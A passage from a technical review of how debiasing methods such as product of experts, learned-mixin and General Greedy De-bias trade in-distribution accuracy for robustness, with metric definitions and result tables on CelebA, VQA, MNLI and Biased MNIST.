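He et al. reported an F1 score for each label. F1 combines the share of a label's samples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. Always answering "entailment" gives an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. On the HANS pairs that test lexical overlap, ordinary BERT scored close to this, at 67.2 and 7.8. DRiFt with handcrafted features scored 77.4 and 70.9, so it distinguished the two labels much better.

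The baseline that deletes every sample solved by the bag-of-words model scored 5.4 and 66.4. It almost never answered "entailment", which is nearly the opposite of what ordinary BERT does. Both models are close to 50% accurate on these pairs, so a single OOD figure would not distinguish them. On QQP, the ID loss from product of experts and learned-mixin likewise comes almost entirely from the duplicates.

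A model can be equally accurate on every label and still rely on a cue. On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, a rule that predicts the digit from colour alone scores 99% on every digit.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Researchers working on images often divide the test data into groups by label and bias feature. In the usual setup for CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos, the label is whether a person's hair is blond and the bias feature is gender, which gives four groups. Blond men make up 0.86% of the training images.

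Average accuracy is in-distribution accuracy if the test set has the same group proportions as the training set. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model is least accurate on, is the measure of robustness. On CelebA, a model could misclassify every blond man and lose less than one point of average accuracy.

Shrestha and colleagues define a measure that covers the cases between these two ways of weighting groups:

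Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

p_g is group g's share of the training data, Acc_g is the accuracy on that group, and the sums run over all groups. The measure equals ID accuracy at α = 1 and weights every group equally at α = 0. Negative values of α give rare groups more weight than common ones.

Which model looks better can depend on the choice of α. Suppose ρ = 0.99, an ordinary model gets 100% of aligned samples and 40% of conflicting samples right, and a debiased model gets 95% and 80% right.

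| α | Weight of aligned samples | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| −1 | 1% | 40.6% | 80.2% |

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most recent figures and compares its own reweighting method, POTER, with earlier ones. POTER gives more weight to training samples whose features resemble those of bias-conflicting samples in a small annotated validation set. Group DRO minimises the loss on the group that currently has the highest loss, and it needs group annotations for the training data. LEIA is a 2026 method based on low-rank adaptation. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which the task is to detect toxicity and the bias feature is the mention of demographic groups.

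| Training | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 ± 0.3 | 47.7 ± 2.1 | 92.1 ± 0.4 | 58.6 ± 1.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 1.7 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 92.6 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 89.9 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.9 |
| POTER | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.5 | 89.9 ± 0.3 | 71.0 ± 0.6 |
| LEIA | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 0.9 | 90.9 ± 0.8 | 72.9 ± 0.2 |

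On CelebA, Just Train Twice loses 6.8 points of average accuracy and POTER loses 3.7, so the loss persists in recent reweighting work. LEIA loses no average accuracy on CelebA but loses 1.2 points on CivilComments.

A reported "average" accuracy is not always ID accuracy. Jo and colleagues also report an average of 12.9% for ordinary training on a two-label version of Colored MNIST. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the colours in that test set must be associated with the wrong label. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, the test set has different group proportions from the training set. The usual remedy is to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which is Acc(α) at α = 1.

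### One model, many accuracies

A single pair of average and worst-group accuracies depends partly on where the model draws the line between labels, and that line is easy to move after training. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, do this by multiplying the model's score for each label by a constant:

prediction = the label c with the highest s_c × ŷ_c

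Here ŷ_c is the model's score for label c and s_c is the constant for that label. Suppose a model gives a photo of a blond man a score of 0.3 for "blond" and 0.7 for "not blond". If s is 3 for "blond" and 1 for "not blond", the scaled scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and the model correctly classifies him as blond. The same constants apply to every photo, so the model will also classify some people with brown hair as blond, which lowers average accuracy.

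Different constants give different pairs of average and worst-group accuracy, and together these form a trade-off curve for one trained model. Seo and Han choose the constants on a validation set with group annotations, then apply them to the test set. Their results on CelebA, over three runs, change how the cost of debiasing looks:

| Model | Average | Worst group | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
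| Ordinary | 95.5 ± 0.4 | 34.5 ± 6.1 | 83.0 |
| Same model, scaled for the worst group | 92.2 ± 1.3 | 82.1 ± 3.7 | 83.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 55.6 ± 6.6 | 74.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.8 ± 0.8 | 75.1 ± 3.6 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.2 ± 0.8 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 87.3 |

Without scaling, Learning from Failure appears to lose three points of average accuracy and gain 21 points on the worst group. But the scaled ordinary model has about the same average accuracy and is 26 points better on the worst group. It also beats Just Train Twice on both measures. Group DRO remains ahead, so scaling doesn't account for every improvement.

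The last column is Seo and Han's summary of the whole curve. Robust coverage is the area under the best combinations of average and worst-group accuracy that scaling can reach. To compute it, they divide the range of average accuracy into 1,000 thresholds. For each threshold t, they take the highest worst-group accuracy among the scalings whose average accuracy is at least t, and then average these values:

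coverage ≈ (1/1000) × Σ_t max { worst-group accuracy : average accuracy ≥ t }

If a model could reach only one point, with 90% average and 80% worst-group accuracy, its coverage would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Seo and Han also compute a version that replaces worst-group accuracy with the mean accuracy over groups.

Coverage is not very sensitive to small in-distribution losses. It weights every threshold equally, including those far below any average accuracy a user would accept. At most thresholds the maximum is the model's best worst-group accuracy, so the few points of average accuracy at the top of the range contribute little to the area.

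Scaling labels also works unusually well on CelebA. Photos without blond hair outnumber blond ones 5.7 to 1, and the worst group belongs to the rarer label, so raising the score for "blond" helps the samples the model gets wrong. On Waterbirds, scaling raised worst-group accuracy only from 76.3% to 81.6%. It should do almost nothing on Biased MNIST, where every background colour biases the model toward its paired digit in the same way. Lowering the score for 3 would help the model classify a 7 on the colour usually paired with 3, but would make it worse at classifying a 3 on the colour usually paired with 7.

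The ordinary model also benefits from group annotations not used in its training, though a small number can be enough. With 1% of CelebA's validation set, scaling still raised worst-group accuracy to 79.2%, but with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Researchers normally tune the other methods on annotated validation data too, so the comparison is fairly even in this respect.

### Tuning on the test distribution

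Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they correct for bias, such as the entropy penalty in learned-mixin or the constant u in Just Train Twice. If researchers choose this setting by OOD accuracy, as Clark and colleagues did for learned-mixin, they will accept a large ID loss for a small OOD gain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The problem is worst for tests such as PAWS, where a model can gain accuracy by reversing its bias.

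Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the choice of tuning data matters. They trained nine versions of each method on CelebA with different learning rates and weight decays, then chose among them by Acc(α) on the validation set, with α between −1 and 2. For group up-weighting, Group DRO and RUBi, accuracy on blond men varied widely with α.

They also could not reproduce the published CelebA results of Learning from Failure. With the default q of 0.7 in the biased model's loss, the main model classified 86% of blond men correctly but did poorly on the other groups. Accuracy with equal group weights was highest at q = 0.1, but that was 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. They ran the CelebA experiments only once, so the 2.5-point difference is uncertain. However, the effect of q on the other groups shows that a loss of in-distribution accuracy can come from a poor hyperparameter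 setting.

Another problem in VQA is that the ID and OOD figures usually come from two separately trained models, so they cannot show how much ID accuracy a particular model lost in becoming more robust. Holding out part of VQA-CP v2's training data would make it possible to test the same model both ID and OOD.

### Trade-off or plain damage

A fall in in-distribution accuracy is part of a trade-off only if out-of-distribution accuracy rises. If both fall, the method has made the model worse. Shrestha and colleagues saw this on their version of Biased MNIST, where unsuitable hyperparameters lowered accuracy on both the majority and the minority groups.

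A stricter test compares a debiased model with the curve of an ordinary one. By that test, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice lost more average accuracy on CelebA than necessary.

Both accuracies clearly fell in one test of a different family of methods. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that leave the training weights alone and instead transform the features from a frozen image model, CLIP. These methods use text descriptions of the bias feature to find the corresponding directions in the feature space, then suppress them. The test used UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two simultaneous biases, the background and a second object in the picture. The figures below are for linear classifiers trained on the resulting features.

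| Features | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP features | 81.2% or 83.9% | 38.7% |
| RoboShot | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| PRISM | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, given the true biases | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, given the true biases | 76.6% | 21.0% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 90.6% | 81.2% |

The first row has two overall figures because the main text and the supplement disagree. The higher one is probably correct, since only it matches the paper's reported gap of 45.16 points between overall and worst-group accuracy. Overall and worst-group accuracy both fall with RoboShot and PRISM, whichever figure is used.

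RoboShot and PRISM normally rely on a language model to list the likely biases, and it is unlikely to list the second object, which the dataset's makers inserted artificially. But even when PRISM was given both biases, it still performed worse than the unchanged features. Mertia and colleagues suggest that this is because the directions for the two biases overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. They also argue that the projection can remove information about the class itself.

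UrbanCars is at most indirect evidence about down-weighting, which changes the training signal but leaves the features available. It also doesn't establish a loss of ID accuracy, because Mertia and colleagues define their target test distribution as one without the spurious correlation, so their "overall" accuracy is an OOD average. The classifiers on projected features might have done better on data with the original correlation, where the remaining traces of background and object would have helped them.

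## Discarded samples and the shrinking of the training data

One explanation for the loss of in-distribution accuracy is that the main model has too little training data. Both 1 − b weighting and product of experts almost remove the gradient from samples that the biased model solves confidently, so the main model learns mostly from the rest. He and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why DRiFt lost accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. The other is that DRiFt is designed for test data that differ from the training data, so it does not optimise accuracy on the training distribution.

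In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues debiased a product-of-experts model against word overlap on MNLI. The model lost accuracy largely on the samples that received little gradient, and adding the biased model back at test time restored the accuracy. A shortage of training data could explain this, but a model that simply stopped using word overlap would also make more errors on those samples.

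### Effective sample size

Statisticians use the effective sample size to describe how much data remains after weighting:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of a sample. If the samples are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average of them is as precise as a plain average of n_eff samples. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change n_eff, so a higher learning rate cannot make up for the lost precision.

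Suppose a training set has 990 bias-aligned samples with weight 0.01 and 10 bias-conflicting samples with weight 1. The weights add up to 19.9 and their squares to about 10.1, so the 1,000 samples are worth about 39. The result depends heavily on how confident the biased model is:

| Biased model's probability on aligned samples | Weight of aligned samples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 597 |
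| 0.99 | 0.01 | 39 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 12 |

The biased model solves the same 990 samples in every row. Real datasets differ in the share of samples a biased model solves. Utama and colleagues found that a word-overlap model assigned the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP but 12% of MNLI.

The formula measures how unevenly the weights are spread, which is different from how much a network learns from each sample. An ordinary network that has learned to classify the aligned images by colour also gets almost no gradient from them, even though each has a weight of 1. Comparing 39 with 1,000 therefore exaggerates how much more an ordinary network learns about the task than one trained with down-weighting.

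### The relaxed loss of General Greedy De-bias

General Greedy De-bias (GGD) is a version of Greedy Gradient Ensemble that Han and colleagues designed to keep the solved samples in training. Its loss is

L = CE(f, Y) − λ · CE(f, σ̂)

CE is cross-entropy, f is the main model's prediction, Y is the true label, and σ̂ is the biased model's output with the probabilities of all wrong labels set to zero. Only the true label contributes to either term. With p and b as the two models' probabilities for that label, the loss becomes

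L = −log p + λb log p = −(1 − λb) log p

GGD therefore gives each sample a weight of 1 − λb, or 1 − λσ in Han and colleagues' notation. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and 1 gives 1 − b weighting. With any value in between, no weight falls below 1 − λ. At λ = 0.95, even a sample that the biased model solves with certainty keeps 5% of its gradient.

Han and colleagues also tried raising λ during training:

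λ = sin(πt / 2T)

where t is the current epoch and T is the total number of epochs. On this schedule λ reaches 0.5 after a third of the training and 0.95 after about four fifths. All samples contribute early on, and the hard ones dominate at the end. The motivation comes from work on datasets with rare classes, where training on all the data produces good internal features but a biased classifier, while resampling balances the classifier and harms the features.

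The comparison of settings used Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999, where about 59,940 training images are aligned and 60 are conflicting. The last two columns of the table are calculated by assuming a biased model that uses only the colour and gives a probability of 0.999 to the digit paired with that colour.

| λ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, ρ = 0.1 | OOD accuracy, ρ = 0 | Total weight, aligned : conflicting | Effective sample size |
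|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 99.87% | 16.24% | 8.95% | 999 : 1 | 60,000 |
| 0.95 | 99.96% | 63.41% | 58.79% | 51 : 1 | about 45,000 |
| 1 | 91.42% | 71.34% | 68.31% | 1 : 1 | about 240 |
| Raised from 0 to 1 | 99.58% | 70.17% | 67.01% | 999 : 1, falling to 1 : 1 | 60,000, falling to about 240 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 was enough to restore in-distribution accuracy to the level of ordinary training. Han and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from having no samples with the spurious correlation. Effective sample size rose from about 240 to about 45,000, which seems to support their conclusion.

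### Recovered learning or renewed use of the colour

The change in λ also altered the balance between the two kinds of sample. At λ = 1, the aligned and conflicting images have equal total weight, so relying on colour gives no overall benefit. At λ = 0.95, the aligned images outweigh the conflicting ones by about 50 to 1, and relying on colour helps again. Since colour alone gives 99.9% accuracy on the ID test, a network can recover its ID accuracy without recognising digits any better.

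The accuracies suggest that this happened to some extent. When λ fell from 1 to 0.95, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the ID test, where almost all images are aligned, and dropped by 9.5 points at ρ = 0, where all are conflicting. If the network had mainly learned to read digits from the extra data, both accuracies should have risen.

The run with rising λ is better evidence for lost learning. It recovered 8.2 points of ID accuracy compared with λ = 1 and lost only 1.3 points of accuracy at ρ = 0. By the end of training, its sample weights were nearly the same as at λ = 1, so training on the aligned images no longer favoured the use of colour. The network seems to have learned something from these images early on that it could not learn from the other images.

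Even so, this network was 33 points more accurate on the ID test than at ρ = 0, while the gap for the network trained at λ = 1 was 23 points. The first network may have relied more on colour and also recognised shapes better, with the two effects roughly cancelling out on conflicting images. Testing both networks on digits without a coloured background would help to separate them.

The ablation has only one figure per setting, but Han and colleagues' main comparison averages four runs. With the single-pixel network as the biased model, ID accuracy at ρ = 0.999 was 86.8 ± 6.4% for λ = 1 and 99.3 ± 0.4% for rising λ. The recovery is therefore reliable, but it can come with a larger loss of accuracy on the ρ = 0 test, which fell from 91.3% to 83.9% under the same schedule at ρ = 0.995.

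### Bringing the samples back late

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a copy of BERT trained on a small random subset of the data as their biased model. They expected it to pick up several biases at once and so reduce the effective amount of training data even further. To counter this, they began with full debiasing and gradually relaxed it. They raised each of the biased model's probabilities to a power α, rescaled the results to add up to 1, and lowered α linearly from 1 to a minimum *a*. At α = 0, the biased model's output is uniform and all samples count equally.

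With a = 0.8, this raised product of experts' accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9%, still below ordinary BERT's 84.5%. But it lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. With 1 − b weighting, accuracy improved on both datasets.

They then tried lower values of a on QQP with 1 − b weighting. Scores on PAWS declined as a fell, and at a = 0 the model behaved like ordinary BERT again. Restoring the full weight of the solved samples at the end of training therefore brought the shortcut back. On Biased MNIST, by contrast, giving those samples full weight at the start and withdrawing it later kept most of the OOD gain. The tasks and biased models differ, but the results suggest that the timing of exposure matters as well as the amount of data.

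### Deleting the solved samples

If near-zero weights lower ID accuracy by removing data, deleting the samples outright should lower it at least as much. A baseline from He and colleagues that deletes every solved sample tests this. The table gives its ID accuracy on SNLI. Ordinary training with the same three main models scored between 85% and 91%.

| Biased model | DRiFt, BERT | Deletion, BERT | Deletion, DA | Deletion, ESIM |
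|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 89.8% | 71.2% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| Handcrafted features | 86.5% | 46.3% | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Bag of words | 84.7% | 35.8% | 27.1% | 22.2% |

In the last row, DA and ESIM fell well below 34.2%, the accuracy from always choosing the most common label. If the bag-of-words model classified about four fifths of the training set correctly, as it did with the test set, deletion left roughly 100,000 pairs. The likely reason for the low accuracy is that the bag-of-words model is wrong on every remaining pair, so a network can learn to avoid whichever label the words suggest. A shortage of data cannot explain the result, because training on a small but representative sample should not push accuracy below 34.2%.

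The synthetic test by He and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the amount of data. They put a word naming one of the three labels in front of each SNLI hypothesis. In the training data, the word named the correct label at a chosen rate and a random label otherwise. In the test data, it was always random.

An ideal biased model for this cue would remove the gradient from the samples where the word was planted to be correct and leave the others unchanged. The word is uninformative in those other samples, so there is no correlation to reverse. Training only on them gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, but accuracy still dropped when the planting rate was high. He et al. attribute the drop to the smaller number of useful samples. At a rate of 0.9, only about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs remain. The cue was random in the test set, so the drop reflects weaker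 learning of the task, not the loss of a useful shortcut.

### Samples that the main model handles differently

Down-weighting a sample lowers in-distribution accuracy only slightly if the main model would have learned only the shortcut from it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, checked how often this is the case. They compared an ordinary BERT with two biased models. One was a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or claim, and the other was TinyBERT, a much smaller model that saw the whole input.

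For each validation sample that both models classified correctly, they removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and recorded the change in the true label's logit. This produced a list of token effects for each model. A low cosine similarity between the two lists means the models relied on different words. To choose a cut-off, two annotators judged 1,000 samples. The similarity scores ranked a pair judged similar above a pair judged different at least 92% of the time.

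On MNLI, BERT treated 32.0% of these samples differently from the hypothesis-only model and 32.4% differently from TinyBERT. On FEVER, the shares were about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MNLI pair, the biased model relied mostly on "never" to predict a contradiction, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. On samples labeled contradiction, though, BERT usually relied on the same cues as the biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest making the weights depend on the label too, for example by down-weighting supported claims in FEVER less.

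They conclude that down-weighting such samples wastes training data, but the comparison alone can't establish this. BERT might rely on a different shortcut, as they acknowledge, and they did not retrain any model with the samples restored. The figures for the hypothesis-only and claim-only models could also be too low, because in those comparisons they looked only at the tokens both models saw, so BERT could count as similar even if it also made good use of the premise.

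In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) did the retraining with a loss that mixes product of experts and ordinary cross-entropy in proportions that vary by sample. Product of experts dominates when the main and biased models rely on the same words, while cross-entropy restores more of the sample's ordinary gradient when they rely on different words. Their comparison includes a simpler loss that adds the same amount of cross-entropy to every sample. They used TinyBERT as the biased model and averaged the figures over six runs.

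| Training | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 ± 0.2% | 62.9 ± 2.7% |
| Product of experts | 81.1 ± 0.4% | 68.0 ± 1.5% |
| Product of experts, mixed by similarity | 82.8 ± 0.3% | 68.1 ± 0.7% |
| Product of experts, fixed cross-entropy term | 83.3 ± 0.3% | 66.6 ± 0.7% |

Mixing by similarity recovered 1.7 of the 3.6 points that product of experts lost on MNLI, with no loss on HANS. This supports the claim that some of the down-weighted samples were useful for training. The fixed term recovered slightly more on MNLI but lost 1.5 points on HANS.

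On FEVER, with the same claim-only biased model, the fixed term gave 86.1% ID and 65.2% OOD accuracy, and mixing by similarity gave 85.5% and 67.0%. The OOD difference is within the noise, and both methods matched or exceeded ordinary BERT's ID accuracy of 85.2%. The fixed term, which restores some gradient to every sample, recovered at least as much ID accuracy as mixing by similarity, which chooses which samples to restore.

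### When the weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that a small weight often doesn't permanently limit what a network learns from a sample. The reasoning above depends on that limit being permanent. Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared for most weights, and networks trained with different weights agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in random initialisation.

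This is because a sufficiently large network can fit every training sample, so it does not have to misclassify some samples to fit others. For a linear classifier on separable data, theory shows that training with cross-entropy converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the samples lie and not on their weights. A small positive weight only delays convergence to that boundary, whereas a weight of zero removes the sample. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting samples from one class did change the network's predictions.

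The same reasoning applies to product of experts. With two labels, the biased model adds a constant δ to the main model's margin m. Once m is large, the loss on the sample is about e^−(m+δ), which is the ordinary loss multiplied by a fixed weight of e^−δ.

Most debiasing experiments on language models stop long before this point. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Modarressi and colleagues trained for three epochs and He and colleagues for eight, so the weights should still have had a strong effect.

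Regularisation can preserve part of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did so, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, but dropout did not. Han and colleagues' main model on Biased MNIST was a ResNet-18, which normally includes batch normalisation. This may be one reason why the small change in λ made such a difference there.

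Later theoretical work supports parts of this account and qualifies others. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the fading effect in terms of margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a result that, when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of weights depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance the training data against the test distribution. *Importance Tempering* (2022) grants that weights do little once a network has converged, but proposes a different change to the loss that moves the decision boundary and raises worst-group accuracy.

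Weighting can also cause a lasting loss of accuracy. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) studies models with more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Equal weights give the lowest error on the majority group but a high error on the minority. Setting the weights according to group size lowers the minority's error but raises the majority's. Both errors then vanish only if the squared signal strength is at least of order d/n₋, where d is the number of input dimensions and n₋ is the size of the minority group. The majority's error therefore depends on the number of minority samples, much as if the training set had shrunk to that size.

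## Under-fitted labels and reversed answer distributions

The effective sample size measures how much training data remains after down-weighting, but not how its labels are distributed. When the bias feature favours certain labels, most of the samples the biased model solves have those labels, so down-weighting removes more of their training signal. The main model may then predict those labels too rarely, which lowers in-distribution (ID) accuracy because they are also the most common. Han and colleagues describe this as under-fitting to some labels, and note that a skewed label distribution can lead to an "inverse" training bias.

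### A question type with mostly "yes" answers

Suppose the correct answer to questions that begin with "is this" is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and that the biased model's only input is the question type. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Each answer's total weight is its share of the samples multiplied by its weight per sample.

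| Training | Biased model's probability of "yes" | Total weight of "yes" | Total weight of "no" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 − b weighting | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% |
| 1 − b weighting | 0.97 | 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 | 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 | 22% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 | 10% |

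Weighting by 1 − b makes the two answers equally common if the biased model is calibrated. If the biased model is slightly overconfident, "no" becomes the dominant answer. Debiased focal loss squares the weights, so it reverses the answer distribution even when the biased model is calibrated.

Product of experts and learned-mixin give the same results by a different route. They fit the combined prediction to the data, so if the image says nothing about the answer, the main model's odds of "yes" multiplied by the biased model's odds should equal the true odds of 9 to 1. Learned-mixin raises the biased model's odds to the power g first. If π is the true share of "yes" and the biased model is calibrated, the main model's odds are

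(π / (1 − π))^(1 − g)

At g = 1 (product of experts), the odds of "yes" are even. At g = 2, they are 1 to 9, as with debiased focal loss. Product of experts also makes "yes" the less likely answer, at 22%, when an overconfident biased model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97.

Product of experts therefore removes the main model's preference for common labels by design. Clark and colleagues derive the method using Bayes' rule, which also divides the biased model's probability by the label's overall frequency. If 60% of answers in the dataset were "yes", this division would leave the main model with a 60% preference for "yes". Clark and colleagues omitted the division. For VQA, they did so because they wanted to remove such preferences anyway.

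With more than two labels, calibrated 1 − b weighting doesn't fully even out the distribution. For two labels with shares π₁ > π₂, the total weight of the first exceeds that of the second by (π₁ − π₂)(1 − π₁ − π₂). This difference is never negative, so the more common label never ends up with less weight. This loss can reverse the distribution only if the biased model is too confident in the common label.

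Whether a change in label weights alters a prediction depends on how clear the image is. Suppose an image is three times as likely to appear with a "yes" question as with a "no" question, and the correct probability of "yes" on ID data is 96%. A main model trained on evenly weighted answers would give 75% and still answer correctly. One trained with "yes" at 22% of the total weight would give 46% and answer "no". If the image made the answer certain, the change in weights would not affect the prediction, so this mechanism should matter most for tasks that are difficult for the main model.

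Evening out the labels is useful when the test labels are balanced. Han and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, after removing training images to make some classes rare. Their biased model was the frequency of each class. When the rarest class had 1% as many images as the most common one, setting λ = 1 raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 66.6% to 71.4%. On an ID test set with the original class frequencies, the tendency to predict common classes, which this training reduced, would have helped accuracy.

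### "Is this" questions and coloured digits

Han and colleagues looked for such a reversal in the pseudo-labels (residual training targets) of Greedy Gradient Ensemble (GGE), the λ = 1 version of General Greedy De-bias (GGD). For "is this" questions in VQA-CP v2, the pseudo-labels had the reverse of the original answer distribution. On Biased MNIST, they stayed balanced across the ten digits because each digit has its own colour and loses about as much weight as the others.

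They use this contrast to explain why GGE loses accuracy on VQA v2 but is relatively stable on the ID test of Biased MNIST. The explanation is only partial, because GGE lost about 13 points on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999. The labels there are balanced, so that loss must have another cause, such as the shortage of useful samples.

With GGE's original loss for VQA, which uses sigmoid outputs, one biased model does not reverse the answer distribution in the example above. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, "yes" still has about 74% of the total target. If two biased models both give "yes" 0.9 and GGE adds their outputs, the share falls to 37%. This case is extreme because GGE trains the second model on what the first leaves unexplained.

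An ablation is consistent with this calculation. Ordinary training scored 63.8% on VQA v2. GGE scored 62.8% with only the answer frequencies of each question type as its biased model, 61.2% with only a network that takes the question as input, and 59.3% with both. In Han and colleagues' example, using the answer frequencies alone made the predictions more uniform.

Every version of GGE matched or beat ordinary training's 46.9% on GQA-OOD, another visual question-answering benchmark, whose training answers had already been balanced by hand. Han and colleagues explain that the biased models were rarely confident on this data, so the pseudo-labels barely differed from the labels. Balanced answers did not protect RUBi, which fell to 7.2% when its biased model used answer frequencies within broad groups of questions.

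### Accuracy by question type

Han and colleagues also compared several methods on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2, with four runs each. All the methods use UpDn, a standard VQA model that attends to objects detected in the image. LM is learned-mixin, and LMH adds the entropy penalty. Both GGD rows use the two biased models described above, and "annealed" means λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The first table shows percent accuracy on VQA v2, the ID test.

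| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 63.57 ± 0.22 | 80.90 ± 0.10 | 42.58 ± 0.27 | 55.75 ± 0.07 |
| RUBi | 58.74 ± 0.54 | 67.17 ± 6.42 | 39.85 ± 1.40 | 54.12 ± 0.84 |
| LM | 63.46 ± 0.17 | 81.15 ± 0.04 | 42.27 ± 0.21 | 55.61 ± 0.34 |
| LMH | 58.06 ± 2.18 | 72.60 ± 6.73 | 37.33 ± 1.75 | 52.39 ± 2.59 |
| GGD, λ = 1 | 59.51 ± 1.34 | 74.77 ± 3.22 | 39.46 ± 1.26 | 53.50 ± 0.69 |
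| GGD, annealed | 62.15 ± 0.93 | 79.25 ± 2.19 | 42.43 ± 0.21 | 54.66 ± 0.32 |

The second table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, the out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 39.81 ± 0.05 | 43.09 ± 0.11 | 12.01 ± 0.09 | 45.81 ± 0.01 |
| RUBi | 46.68 ± 0.89 | 68.43 ± 3.86 | 11.64 ± 0.26 | 44.53 ± 0.17 |
| LM | 49.13 ± 1.07 | 72.38 ± 3.12 | 14.49 ± 0.71 | 46.42 ± 0.04 |
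| LMH | 53.30 ± 0.70 | 73.47 ± 0.38 | 31.90 ± 4.37 | 47.92 ± 0.10 |
| GGD, λ = 1 | 56.95 ± 0.34 | 87.02 ± 0.30 | 25.97 ± 1.35 | 49.40 ± 0.28 |
| GGD, annealed | 59.37 ± 0.26 | 88.23 ± 0.29 | 38.11 ± 1.05 | 49.82 ± 0.40 |

Yes/no questions account for most of the ID loss. The overall figures imply that they make up about 38% of VQA v2, yet they contribute nearly 60% of the loss for both LMH and GGD at λ = 1. RUBi's drop of almost 14 points on these questions is probably overstated, because its three figures average to about 57%, not the reported 58.74%. The loss also varied a lot between runs for RUBi and LMH.

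This pattern fits label under-fitting, since a yes/no question has only one alternative answer and a small change in the model's preference can flip its answer. But the tables don't include how often each model answered "yes", so this explanation can't be confirmed from them. Accuracy on "other" questions also fell by two to three points with LMH and GGD at λ = 1, and weaker learning of the task could explain losses on every question type.

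Annealing λ raised accuracy on both datasets, including by 12 points on number questions in VQA-CP v2. A method that only restored the old answer preferences should have lost accuracy there. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to "number" and "other" questions having fewer training samples, so that these questions suffer more when GGE discards the easy ones. This is plausible for number questions. However, "other" questions make up nearly half of VQA v2, though many of their individual answers are rare, and they improved by only 0.4 points on VQA-CP v2.

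### What the entropy penalty changes

LM and LMH differ only in the entropy penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. On VQA v2, the penalty lowered accuracy by 5.4 points overall and by 8.6 points on yes/no questions. On VQA-CP v2, it raised accuracy by 4.2 points. About two thirds of that gain came from number questions, where accuracy rose by 17 points. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on "other" questions and by 1.1 points on yes/no questions.

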